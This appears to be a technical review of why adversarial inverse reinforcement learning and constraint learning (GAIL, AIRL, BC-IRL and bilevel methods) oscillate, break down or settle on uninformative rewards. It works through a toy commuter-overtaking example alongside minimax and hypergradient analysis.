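# Instability and degenerate solutions in adversarial reward and constraint learning

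## Learning rewards and constraints by nested optimization

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each action, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recordings of an expert, someone who already behaves well, and searches for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write the reward down, as with good driving. Some related methods look for a constraint, meaning something the expert took care to avoid, and others only copy the behaviour. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes plain imitation, which learns how the expert acts, from IRL, which tries to learn why.

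Many modern versions of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alternate between two opposing steps. One trains a program to score well on the current reward, and the other revises the reward so that the expert again scores higher than the program. The results can be very good, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous driving among the areas where IRL holds the state of the art. But the training also has a bad reputation because it can oscillate, break down, or settle on a reward that fits the recordings but reveals nothing about what the expert wanted.

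### A driver on record

In a simple example, a commuter is behind a slow lorry and at each step either waits or overtakes. Waiting keeps the car behind the lorry, and overtaking puts it on a clear road, where the only action is to drive on. A camera records many mornings, and in the recordings the commuter overtakes at one in four of the steps spent behind the lorry.

The situation is a small Markov decision process. It has states (behind the lorry, clear road), actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor makes later steps count for less. With a factor of 0.8, the steps have weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, which add up to 5. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Behind the lorry, the commuter waits with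 probability three-quarters and overtakes with probability one-quarter. J(π, r) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π under reward r.

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each pair of state and action, again with later visits discounted. For the commuter the sum is easy. The car is still behind the lorry at step t with probability 0.75 to the power t, and that step has weight 0.8 to the power t. The product is 0.6 to the power t, and summing over all steps gives 2.5. A quarter of that goes to overtaking. Two cruder policies make useful comparisons:

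| State and action | Commuter | Always overtake | Always wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the lorry, wait | 1.875 | 0 | 5 |
| Behind the lorry, overtake | 0.625 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear road, drive on | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |

For any reward, J is the sum of each entry in a column multiplied by the reward for that pair. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on an older theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that matches the expert's column therefore matches the expert's behaviour.

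The entropy bonus is an extra reward for acting unpredictably. At each state it equals the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Without the bonus, a driver who sometimes waits and sometimes overtakes in the same state can only be optimal if the two actions are exactly equally good. With it, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q is the total reward that follows from that action, so a driver who waits three times as often as he overtakes values waiting more by log 3. A reward without the bonus may also have many best policies. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bonus makes the best policy unique under mild conditions. *A Lecture Note on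 Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the model with the bonus is equivalent to the dynamic discrete choice model from economics, which attributes the apparent randomness to private shocks in what each option is worth to the person choosing.

Even in this example, the reward cannot be recovered from the recordings if it is hidden. If the commuter's reward were zero everywhere, the entropy bonus alone would lead to waiting about 75.5 percent of the time, because waiting keeps a choice open for another step and overtaking ends it. The recordings show 75 percent, so they fit both a patient driver and one with almost no preferences. Dropping the bonus makes the reward even harder to identify, since every policy is optimal when the reward is zero. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, go further and note that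 zero is often the only reward under which a real expert is exactly optimal.

### The return gap as a game

Since the true reward is out of reach, most methods aim for a policy that does about as well as the expert whatever the true reward may be. The return gap is the expert's expected total minus the learned policy's, under some reward r. The learner looks for the policy whose worst gap is smallest:

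min over policies π, max over rewards r:  J(expert, r) − J(π, r)

The best thing about this approach is that it doesn't require learning the true reward. If the true reward is among the candidates, the gap under it cannot be larger than the largest gap over the whole set, so a policy that makes the largest gap small is nearly as good as the expert. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) build a general theory of imitation on this game and point out that the game's value is zero when the learner can represent the expert's policy.

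For the policy that always overtakes, with rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the worst-case reward is +1 wherever the table shows more visits by the commuter than by the policy, and −1 everywhere else. This gives +1 for waiting, −1 for overtaking and −1 for driving on a clear road. The commuter totals −1.25 and the policy totals −5, a gap of 3.75. The reward penalizes driving on a clear road, though it is implausible that the commuter dislikes clear roads. The maximization finds a reward that separates the expert from the current policy, and such a reward need not explain the expert's behavior.

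### Two loops or one

The textbook way to play this game is a double loop:

1. Train a policy on the current reward until it is as good as it can get.
2. Revise the reward to widen the gap between the expert and that policy.
3. Go back to the first step.

Training the policy is the inner problem here, and choosing the reward is the outer problem. Nested optimization refers to this training procedure and does not imply that the trained model itself searches or plans. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) give this nested loop as the standard form of adversarial IRL.

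In the commuter example, the optimization cycles if the entropy bonus is left out and each step is solved fully. Against the policy that always overtakes, the worst-case reward is +1 for waiting and −1 for the rest. The best policy for that reward is to wait forever. Against that policy, the worst-case reward flips all three signs, and the best policy becomes overtaking at once. This returns the loop to its starting point, so it repeats until stopped and never produces the commuter's actual habit, which is a mixture.

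Practical algorithms damp this. In the version Swamy and colleagues set out in 2023, the reward step uses the average of all past policies instead of the latest one and penalizes extreme choices. The inner loop must still solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, and they prove that in the worst case the number of trial actions this takes grows exponentially with the length of the task.

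The single-loop scheme therefore alternates one round of policy improvement with one small gradient step on the reward. The reward step takes little computation. It averages the gradient of the reward over the expert's data, subtracts the same average over the policy's data, and moves the reward parameters in that direction. Chen and colleagues call this scheme "non-adversarial" and reserve "adversarial" for the double loop. Their usage differs from the rest of the literature, where the best-known adversarial method has a single loop.

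Sources also disagree about which design is stable. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that full best responses make policy training unstable because they differ from round to round. Zeng and colleagues say that people repeatedly solve the inner problem to ensure stability, which requires a lot of data. Both can be right, because a full solution gives the reward step accurate information but also lets the policy jump from one extreme to the other, as the commuter's did.

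### GAIL, AIRL and constraint inference

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, borrows its machinery from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces images and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. GAIL replaces the images with pairs of state and action. A classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the expert and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas use the opposite convention.) The objective is

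min over π, max over D:  E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where E means a sum over the discounted visits of the expert or the policy, H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ sets the size of the entropy bonus. The first two terms are large when the discriminator classifies well, so the policy lowers them by producing pairs that look like the expert's.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator D is the expert's occupancy divided by the sum of the expert's and learner's occupancies. If the learner overtakes at every second step, D is 0.69 for waiting and 0.43 for the other two state-action pairs. GAIL trains the policy on the reward −log(1 − D), which is 1.18 for waiting and 0.56 for the other two, so the learner gradually waits more. Once the learner matches the commuter, D is one half everywhere and every action has the same reward.

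The practical algorithm is a single loop. Each round collects new behaviour from the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and takes one policy step using trust region policy optimization, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions, never got past 60 percent. Cloning did better on one task, a reaching arm. Ho and Ermon set the entropy bonus to zero on eight of the nine tasks, although much of their theory depends on it.

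Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) keeps the two-sided training and tries to get a usable reward out of it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that GAIL's discriminator is no use as a reward once it outputs one half everywhere. Their discriminator has a fixed structure:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)),  with f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

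Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and g and h are learned functions. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which reduces to f − log π(a|s) when the formula for D is substituted. This is the learned score f plus an entropy bonus. After training, the user keeps g as the reward, while h is meant to absorb the parts of f that are specific to the training environment. When used only for imitation, AIRL and GAIL perform about equally well. On a simulated four-legged "ant", Fu and colleagues report average scores of 1,239 for AIRL, 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. On a running "half-cheetah", AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643.

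Constraint inference instead starts from a known reward, and the learner treats high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided as probably forbidden. If the commuter is plainly in a hurry but never uses the empty hard shoulder, driving on it is presumably forbidden.

### Which problem sits inside

A bilevel problem is an optimization problem whose objective depends on the solution to another optimization problem. In the form that Zeng and colleagues study, the outer variable x sets the reward, the inner problem finds the best policy π*(x) for that reward, and the outer objective f(x, π*(x)) scores the result. The outer objective might measure how well the resulting behaviour agrees with human ratings, so the two levels need not have opposing objectives. A minimax game is the special case where one level minimizes the same objective that the other maximizes.

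The gradient for the outer variable, called the hypergradient, must generally account for how the inner solution shifts when the outer variable changes. In the special case of a minimax game, this extra term vanishes at an exact best response, because small changes in the policy no longer alter its score to first order. The reward step can therefore be a difference of two averages, but this simplification depends on the best response being exact.

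Nesting also implies an order of play, as in a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, where the leader commits first and the follower responds to that choice. The outer problem is the leader. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this idea to a different pair of players, a policy and a learned model of the environment. It recommends that the follower learn quickly and the leader slowly, and says that either player can lead.

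Most IRL methods optimize the reward in an outer loop and the policy in an inner loop. GAIL's formula reverses this order, with the policy outside and the discriminator inside. Descriptions of the field don't always make this distinction. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups all the adversarial methods together, with the reward in the outer loop. Both orders give the same value under the classical condition that the objective is convex for the minimizing player and concave for the other. Ho and Ermon prove that this condition holds when the learner chooses occupancy measures directly. Similarly, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the search for a reward is a convex problem, provided the inner problem has an exact solution for every reward.

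Without this condition, the order matters, as the commuter example also shows. Suppose the learner can only pick one of the two rigid policies, always overtake or always wait. If the policy is chosen first, the smallest possible gap is 3.75, from always overtaking. If the reward is chosen first, the gap is zero. The commuter's column in the table is a weighted average of the other two (five-eighths overtaking, three-eighths waiting), so no reward can score the commuter above both rigid policies. The best reward to choose first is therefore one that makes the two policies equally good, such as a reward of zero everywhere. If the learner can randomize between the policies, the gap is again zero in both orders.

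Neural networks are not rigid in this way, but their objectives are not convex in the weights, so the classical guarantee does not cover them. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that most minimax problems in machine learning, including GANs, are sequential games that people analyse as if both players moved at once. Their simplest example of why the order matters is the function sin(x + y), with x minimizing and y maximizing. The player who moves second can always reach its best value, so the result is 1 when y moves second and −1 when x does. At any fixed pair of choices, at least one player would do better by changing its own.

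### Three failures under one name

Papers on these methods often use "unstable" loosely. *DriveMLP* (2026), on autonomous driving, describes GAIL and AIRL as "computationally expensive and unstable at scale" but does not elaborate. *rePIRL* (2026), on reasoning in language models, calls the instability of adversarial training well known and reports the same pattern in preliminary experiments without describing it. Kang is more precise and distinguishes three possible problems with AIRL: the alternating updates may fail to converge, collapse onto a few kinds of behaviour, or settle at a point that is not optimal.

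Three outcomes are worth distinguishing. The first is non-convergence, where the policy and the reward keep changing, like the commuter's endless switch between waiting and overtaking.

The second is breakdown, where the training signal becomes unusable and performance collapses or never improves. For example, if the policy never waits, the ideal discriminator assigns probability D = 1 to waiting being the expert's behavior, and the GAIL reward for waiting is infinite.

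The third failure, convergence to a bad solution, is the hardest to notice. The curves flatten and the gradients vanish, but the reward or the policy is wrong. One example is a reward of zero that reproduces the commuter's habits to within half a percentage point, which would look like a success on a plot of training progress. Smaller learning steps may reduce oscillation, but they don't fix an uninformative reward.

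## Errors from an inner problem that is not fully solved

In practice, the compute budget allows only a few hundred policy steps, or a single one, before each reward update. The update therefore uses a policy that is not fully optimized, which introduces an error. The size of this error depends on the formula used for the update and on how flat the inner problem is near its solution.

### Two ways to compute a hypergradient

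Let x stand for the outer variables (the parameters of the reward) and w for the inner ones (the parameters of the policy). The inner problem minimizes g(x, w) and has the solution w*(x). The outer problem minimizes f(x, w*(x)). By the chain rule, the hypergradient is

df/dx = ∂f/∂x + (dw*/dx)ᵀ ∂f/∂w

The hard part is dw*/dx, which is how far the fully trained policy would shift if the reward changed slightly.

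Implicit differentiation gets it from the fact that the slope of g is zero at w*. When x changes, w* has to move so that the slope stays zero, and this gives

dw*/dx = −H⁻¹ ∂²g/∂w∂x

where H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of g with respect to w and so measures its curvature. Unrolling instead treats the inner training run as one long formula. Each gradient step is a differentiable function of x and of the previous w, so software can apply the chain rule backwards through all of them. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes the first method as differentiating the optimality conditions and the second as differentiating the path of the algorithm.

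The implicit formula needs a unique inner solution, which *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) explicitly assumes. It also needs an invertible H, and *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that a nondegenerate local minimum is enough for this. A unique minimum does not guarantee that H is invertible. For example, w⁴/4 − xw has exactly one minimum, at the cube root of x, but when x = 0 the curvature there is zero and the derivative of the minimizer with respect to x is infinite. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) proves a substitute theorem for one class of problems with such flat minima, under extra smoothness conditions, but the outer objective becomes less smooth as the inner minimum gets flatter.

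The formula also assumes that training has reached w*. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* that when the solution is only approximate, the formula's error has no guaranteed bound, and the resulting step may not even be in a descent direction.

Unrolling works at any point, but it requires storing every intermediate w. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to differentiate through only the last K steps. Suppose the inner problem is strongly convex, with curvature at least μ > 0, and let α be the inner step size. Shaban and colleagues prove that the truncation error is then at most a constant times (1 − αμ)ᴷ/(αμ). This bound shrinks exponentially in K, but very slowly when αμ is small.

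### An outer step in the wrong direction

Suppose a single reward setting x governs two policy parameters, and full training would bring both of them to x:

g = ½(w₁ − x)² + ½ · 0.01 · (w₂ − x)²

The true sensitivity of each parameter to x is 1. The curvature is 1 for w₁ and 0.01 for w₂. With an inner step size of 0.1, each training step closes a tenth of the remaining distance for w₁ and a thousandth for w₂. Five unrolled steps therefore recover 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 of the true sensitivity for w₁ and 1 − 0.999⁵ = 0.005 for w₂.

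Now let the outer objective be f = w₁ − 3w₂. After full training, raising x by one unit would raise both parameters by one and lower f by 2. The hypergradient is therefore −2, and x should go up. The unrolled estimate is 0.41 − 3 × 0.005, or about +0.39, so the update lowers x. The estimate has the wrong sign until the 406th inner step.

Starting the inner run from a better w does not correct this. Even if w₁ and w₂ start exactly at x, five steps still yield 0.41 and 0.005, because the calculation treats the starting point as fixed.

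Implicit differentiation has the same weakness in practice. A neural network has too many weights for H to be inverted directly, so the software approximates the inverse with the first K terms of a series. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that this gives the same answer as K unrolled steps when the inner problem is quadratic. Truncating the series is roughly like adding 1/(αK) to every curvature. In the example, that adds 2, which is far larger than a curvature of 0.01. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Will Bilevel Optimizers Benefit from Loops* that unrolling a constant number of inner steps can leave an error that more outer steps never eliminate, even when the inner problem is strongly convex.

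Still, the damage is often small. Shaban and colleagues prove that a truncated gradient gives a descent direction under certain conditions, including that x does not appear directly in f and that x has enough components to adjust each inner parameter independently. The example violates the second condition because a single setting controls two parameters.

In their experiments, approximating the gradient usually lowered accuracy only slightly. In one experiment, the outer problem learned a weight for each of 5,000 handwritten digits, half of them mislabelled, so that a classifier trained on the weighted digits would do well on correctly labelled ones. Test accuracy was 87.5 percent when differentiating through only one of the 100 inner steps and 88.3 percent when differentiating through all 100. In a task with CIFAR-100 photographs, the one-step gradient sometimes pointed against the true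 one, yet accuracy fell only from 34.7 to 34.4 percent.

Both experiments used linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the curvature away from zero. When Shaban and colleagues used a neural network without the penalty, the error no longer decayed exponentially with K. Policy training is usually more like the unpenalized neural network, so the small losses on digits and photographs are weak evidence about reward learning.

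### Why the return gap needs no derivative through the policy

Maximum-entropy reward learning, the version with the entropy bonus, avoids the hard term altogether. Its outer objective is the return gap under the reward r with parameters x:

G(x) = J(expert, r) − max over π [J(π, r) + H(π)]

(H(π) is the policy's entropy here, not the Hessian.) As in other minimax games, the shift in the best policy drops out when the best response is exact, which economists know as the envelope theorem. What remains is the difference of two averages:

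dG/dx = E_expert[∇r] − E_π*[∇r]

where ∇r is the derivative of the reward with respect to x, π* is the optimal policy, and E again sums over discounted visits.

Chen and colleagues add that G(x) equals the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under π*, so climbing this gradient makes the recorded actions more probable. The gradient takes surprisingly little computation, given that the likelihood depends on x only through the policy. If the policy were not optimal, computing the gradient would require the full hypergradient.

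The same simplification helps to explain why minimax problems can be solved with rough inner solutions. Ji and colleagues report that in minimax problems, taking one inner step per outer step often works better than taking many, whereas general bilevel problems benefit from a more accurate inner solution. They attribute the difference to the second derivatives in the bilevel gradient, which are more sensitive to errors in the inner solution.

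### The same formula with a half-trained policy

The formula still assumes that π* is optimal. If a half-trained policy π̂ takes its place, the error in the gradient is the difference in visits to each pair, multiplied by ∇r and summed. Taking absolute values gives a bound:

size of the error ≤ B · Σ |ρ_π̂(s, a) − ρ_π*(s, a)|

Here ρ is the occupancy measure and B is the largest size that ∇r takes at any pair.

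The commuter behind the lorry shows how bad these errors can get. The reward is x for each step of waiting and zero for everything else. With the entropy bonus and a discount factor of 0.8, the commuter's habits correspond to an x of about −0.01. If the current value of x is 0.36, which is too high, the best policy for that reward waits 90 percent of the time and makes 3.21 discounted visits to waiting, while the commuter makes 1.875. The correct gradient is the commuter's count minus the policy's, or −1.34, so the reward for waiting should fall.

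But if the policy still waits only half the time because it has barely trained on this reward, it collects 0.83 visits. The gradient is then +1.04, which raises a reward that was already too high. The two occupancy measures differ by 4.76 in total and B is 1, so the error bound is 4.76. The actual error is half that, 2.38, because both measures add up to 5 and a surplus at one pair implies a shortfall at another.

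This error may be hard to see in a training curve. A policy that waits 85 percent of the time reaches 98.3 percent of the best attainable total under this reward, bonus included, and most people would call it trained. But its gradient is −0.78 instead of −1.34, 42 percent too small in magnitude. This happens because, near the optimum, the policy's score falls with the square of its error, while its visits change in direct proportion to the error.

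The envelope argument removes the need to differentiate through training, but policy training is still slowest in directions where the objective is flat. Errors in the occupancy measure last longest in those directions.

### Many solutions and warm starts

All of this assumes that the inner problem has a single solution. Large networks usually have a continuum of equally good ones, so H is singular and infinitely many values of dw*/dx satisfy the implicit equation. The inner solution that training finds depends on where it starts.

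Vicol and colleagues compare two ways of starting the inner optimization. A cold start resets the inner parameters to the same initial values before every outer step. A warm start continues from where the last inner run ended, which takes far less computation and is much more common. The two are equivalent if the inner problem is strongly convex and each run converges, but they can differ greatly when the inner problem has many solutions.

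Their test compressed 10,000 handwritten digits into one synthetic image with a learned label that could mix several digits. The inner problem trained a linear classifier on that single image, and the outer problem adjusted the image and label so that the classifier did well on the real digits:

| Procedure | Accuracy on the real digits |
|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% |
| Warm start | 90.8% |
| New classifier trained on the image from the warm start | 12.9% |

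Guessing would score about 10 percent. The warm-started classifier was good, but the image it was trained on was nearly useless. The label kept shifting between digits during training, and the classifier's weights retained something from each version. In a smaller experiment with two learned points, the pair at any stage of training was not enough to train a good classifier from scratch.

*Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) describes the finding as overfitting and information leakage, and notes that Vicol and colleagues did not study cold starts with a fixed number of inner steps. The effect does not always occur. Vicol and colleagues cite earlier work on tuning penalties and noise levels in which retraining from scratch gave better results than the jointly trained model.

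Reward learning has the same structure, with the reward in place of the synthetic image. In an extreme version of the commuter example, there is no entropy bonus and the reward ends at zero everywhere just as the policy reaches 75 percent waiting. The policy then stops changing and continues to imitate the commuter perfectly, but a new policy trained on the same reward would stay wherever it began. The success of the jointly trained policy is therefore poor evidence about the reward. The direct test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it.

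### BC-IRL: differentiating through policy training

*BC-IRL* (2023) runs this test and proposes a method that keeps the derivative removed by the envelope argument. Its outer loss is the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's in the recorded states. The inner problem is a single policy step on the current reward, starting from the previous policy. The reward step differentiates through that update, so it changes the reward in the direction that would have moved the updated policy closer to the expert.

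This is unrolling with K = 1 and a warm start, which should be badly biased according to the argument so far. It still worked, and the number of inner steps made little difference on a simple navigation task. One possible reason is that the reward does not appear directly in the outer loss, one of the conditions that Shaban and colleagues identified.

In that navigation task a point had to reach the centre of a plane. The figures are squared distances from the goal, averaged over three runs:

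| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same starting area | New policy, new starting area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning, an earlier maximum-entropy method, had the best policy during joint training but the worst reward afterwards. This resembles the synthetic image, though a reward that is merely hard to optimize would produce the same result. AIRL did learn rewards of that kind, high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else, so a new policy starting away from those paths had little to guide it. With three times as much training, the new policy got to within 0.08.

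The main test of generalization used a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. The methods learned from 100 demonstrations with targets in a cube 0.2 metres wide. With targets from the same cube, new policies trained on BC-IRL's frozen reward succeeded 100 percent of the time, and those trained on AIRL's succeeded 96 percent of the time. With targets from a cube 0.55 metres wide, the rates fell to 76 and 34 percent. Policies that GAIL and behavioural cloning had learned in the small cube succeeded 37 and 35 percent of the time in the larger one, without further training.

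The experiment does not isolate the effect of the extra derivative, because BC-IRL also changes the outer loss. BC-IRL's advantage also shrank when an obstacle blocked the route in the navigation task. The jointly trained policy ended 0.08 from the goal, while a retrained policy ended 0.62 away, with large differences between runs. In that setting, a variant that differentiated through a longer planning procedure failed to learn a reward.

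### Scoring the policy that training actually returns

Constraints make the inner solution harder to differentiate. The best policy within a safety limit may not be unique, and a small change in the limit can change it abruptly, so the derivative that both methods estimate may not exist. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) instead define the outer objective as the expected loss of the policy returned by a fixed training algorithm, averaged over the algorithm's randomness. This expected loss is well defined however many optimal policies there are.

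To estimate the outer gradient, the method replaces every reward and constraint value used in training with a weighted coin flip that has the same average. If values lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 otherwise. The outer variables then influence training only through the odds of the flips, which are known exactly. The estimator multiplies the outer loss of the returned policy, measured relative to that of the starting policy, by the sum over all flips of the derivative of the log-probability of the observed outcome. It then adds the direct effect of the outer variables on the loss. This gives an unbiased gradient without an inverse Hessian or differentiation through the policy updates. Every inner run begins from the same initial policy, so, unlike with a warm start, nothing carries over from earlier rewards.

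The gradient is exact for the policy the algorithm returns, but that policy may fall short of the ideal one by an amount that depends on what the policy network can represent. The gradient is also noisy, because the sum of derivatives grows with the length of the inner run. In Saxena and Aggarwal's bound, halving both the inner and the outer error tolerance multiplies the number of trial steps by about 256. They say this is a property of their construction, not a proven minimum.

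## Cycling between the policy and the learned reward

Even with exact gradients, the policy and the reward can cycle indefinitely. The simplest example is the game f(x, y) = xy, where one player picks x to make the product small and the other picks y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. Reward learning contains this game because the return gap is a sum of such products, one for each state-action pair. In each product, the policy controls x, which is the expert's visits to that pair minus the policy's own, and y is the pair's reward.

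If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the updates are

x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx

From (1, 0), a step of size 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1). The step is perpendicular to the line back to the solution, so it follows a tangent to the circle around the solution and ends slightly outside that circle. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that each step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps, and smaller steps slow this growth but never reverse it.

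The extragradient method looks ahead. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, then goes back and applies that gradient from where it started. From (1, 0) the trial point is (1, 0.1) and the real step ends at (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer to the solution. The squared distance now changes by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴. These are the distances after 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from (1, 0):

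| Update rule | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Alternating steps (y responds to the new x) | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient steps | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous steps, with a penalty of 0.1y² on the second player | 0.63 |

Most adversarial imitation code alternates, and in this game alternating steps stay on a closed loop without approaching the solution.

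### Rotation and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a game is the matrix that describes how each player's update direction changes with each variable. For xy, its rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are i and −i. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the players approach the solution (if negative) or leave it (if positive), and the imaginary part gives the speed at which they rotate around it. Both real parts are zero for xy, so the players only rotate. With η = 0.1, each step turns the pair by 5.7 degrees, so a full turn takes about 63 steps.

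Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, traced the convergence problems of GANs to eigenvalues with a zero real part and eigenvalues with a large imaginary part. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) still uses the same test. A large imaginary part requires a smaller step size even when the real part is negative. If the eigenvalues are −a ± bi, simultaneous steps converge only when the step size η is below 2a/(a² + b²). With a = 0.01, this limit is 200 when there is no rotation (b = 0) and about 0.02 when b = 1.

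A year later, the same three researchers reduced GAN training to two numbers in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018). In their "Dirac-GAN", all the real data sit at 0, the generator produces a single point θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. In an imitation version, the expert would always hold the steering wheel at zero and the learner would always hold it at θ. With the usual logistic loss, the eigenvalues at the solution are ±i/2. The discriminator pushes the generator towards the data, and its slope is steepest when the generator arrives, so the generator overshoots and the process repeats from the other side.

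Mescheder and colleagues attribute the failure to converge to data that occupy only a thin set, such as a point or a surface. There, nothing pushes the discriminator's slope back to zero, even when the generator already matches the data. Earlier work had proved local convergence for distributions with a density, under some further assumptions.

### Penalties, learning rates and averages

A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for having a steep slope. In the game xy, this means subtracting (β/2)y² from the second player's objective, which changes the eigenvalues to

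−β/2 ± √(β²/4 − 1)

The real part is now negative for every β above zero, and the rotation disappears once β reaches 2. With finite steps and a small penalty, β must also exceed η for the updates to converge. The last row of the table uses β = 0.2.

Whether training converges depends partly on the form of the penalty. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalties pulling the slope towards zero make training converge locally if the generator can reproduce the data exactly and some regularity conditions hold. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, pulls the slope towards a fixed nonzero value instead. It fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN, although it has worked well in practice. On two-dimensional test problems, the zero-centred penalties did only slightly better than no penalty. On ImageNet, training without a penalty quickly collapsed to a few kinds of image, while training with one was stable.

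Giving the two players different learning rates does not stop the cycling in the game f = xy. If y learns r times as fast as x, the eigenvalues become ±i√r, so the players rotate faster with no damping. Mescheder and colleagues also found no benefit from unequal rates on the Dirac-GAN. Unequal rates help when the faster player's objective is curved in that player's own variable. In the game f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2, the best reply to any x is y = 2x, and against that reply x = 0 is the best choice. At equal rates the eigenvalues are ±i√3, and any r above 1 gives them negative real parts.

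Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove more generally that a sufficiently regular stationary point is stable for all ratios above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local solution of the game in which the slower player commits first. The ratio also strongly affected image GANs trained on the CIFAR-10 and CelebA datasets, and there was a trade-off between the ratio and the strength of the gradient penalty.

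Another common remedy is to average all the settings visited so far. For xy, with alternating steps, the average's distance from the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. With simultaneous steps, the average gets closer at first, but after 1,000 steps of size 0.1 it is about 1.4 times as far from the solution as the starting point was.

A guarantee for the average iterate may be of little use. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) points out that the last iterate may still cycle under such a guarantee, and that averaging neural networks is intractable. "Optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from the previous gradient much as the extragradient method does, can make the last iterate converge when each player sees the other's exact probabilities. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret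 Learning* (2020) shows that, for a broad family of learning rules, this convergence fails when the players see only each other's sampled moves.

### One state and two actions

A reward learner can also cycle without any rotation. Suppose the learner makes a single choice between left and right, and the expert picks each option half the time. The learned reward is w for left and zero for right, and τ is the weight of the entropy bonus. The best policy picks left with probability σ(w/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the one-state case of the game Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse.

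The gradient of the return gap is the expert's frequency of going left minus the policy's, so gradient ascent on the reward is

w ← w + η(½ − σ(w/τ))

The solution is w = 0. Near it, σ(w/τ) is approximately ½ + w/(4τ), so each step multiplies w by 1 − η/(4τ). This factor lies between −1 and 1 only if η is below 8τ. None of the errors from a half-trained policy are present here, because σ(w/τ) is the exact best response. The trouble is that a small τ makes the policy swing widely when the reward changes slightly. With τ = 0.1, the limit on the step size is 0.8:

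| Step size η | Factor per step near the solution | Long-run behaviour of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | settles at 50% left |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | settles at 50% left, overshooting every time |
| 1.0 | −1.5 | alternates between 86% and 14% left |
| 2.0 | −4 | alternates between 99.3% and 0.7% left |

This is overshooting along a single line, so it can be fixed with a smaller step, which would not fix the outward spiral in xy. If the expert goes left with probability q, the step-size limit is 2τ/(q(1 − q)). The limit is 12.5τ when q = 0.8 and is lowest, at 8τ, when q = 0.5.

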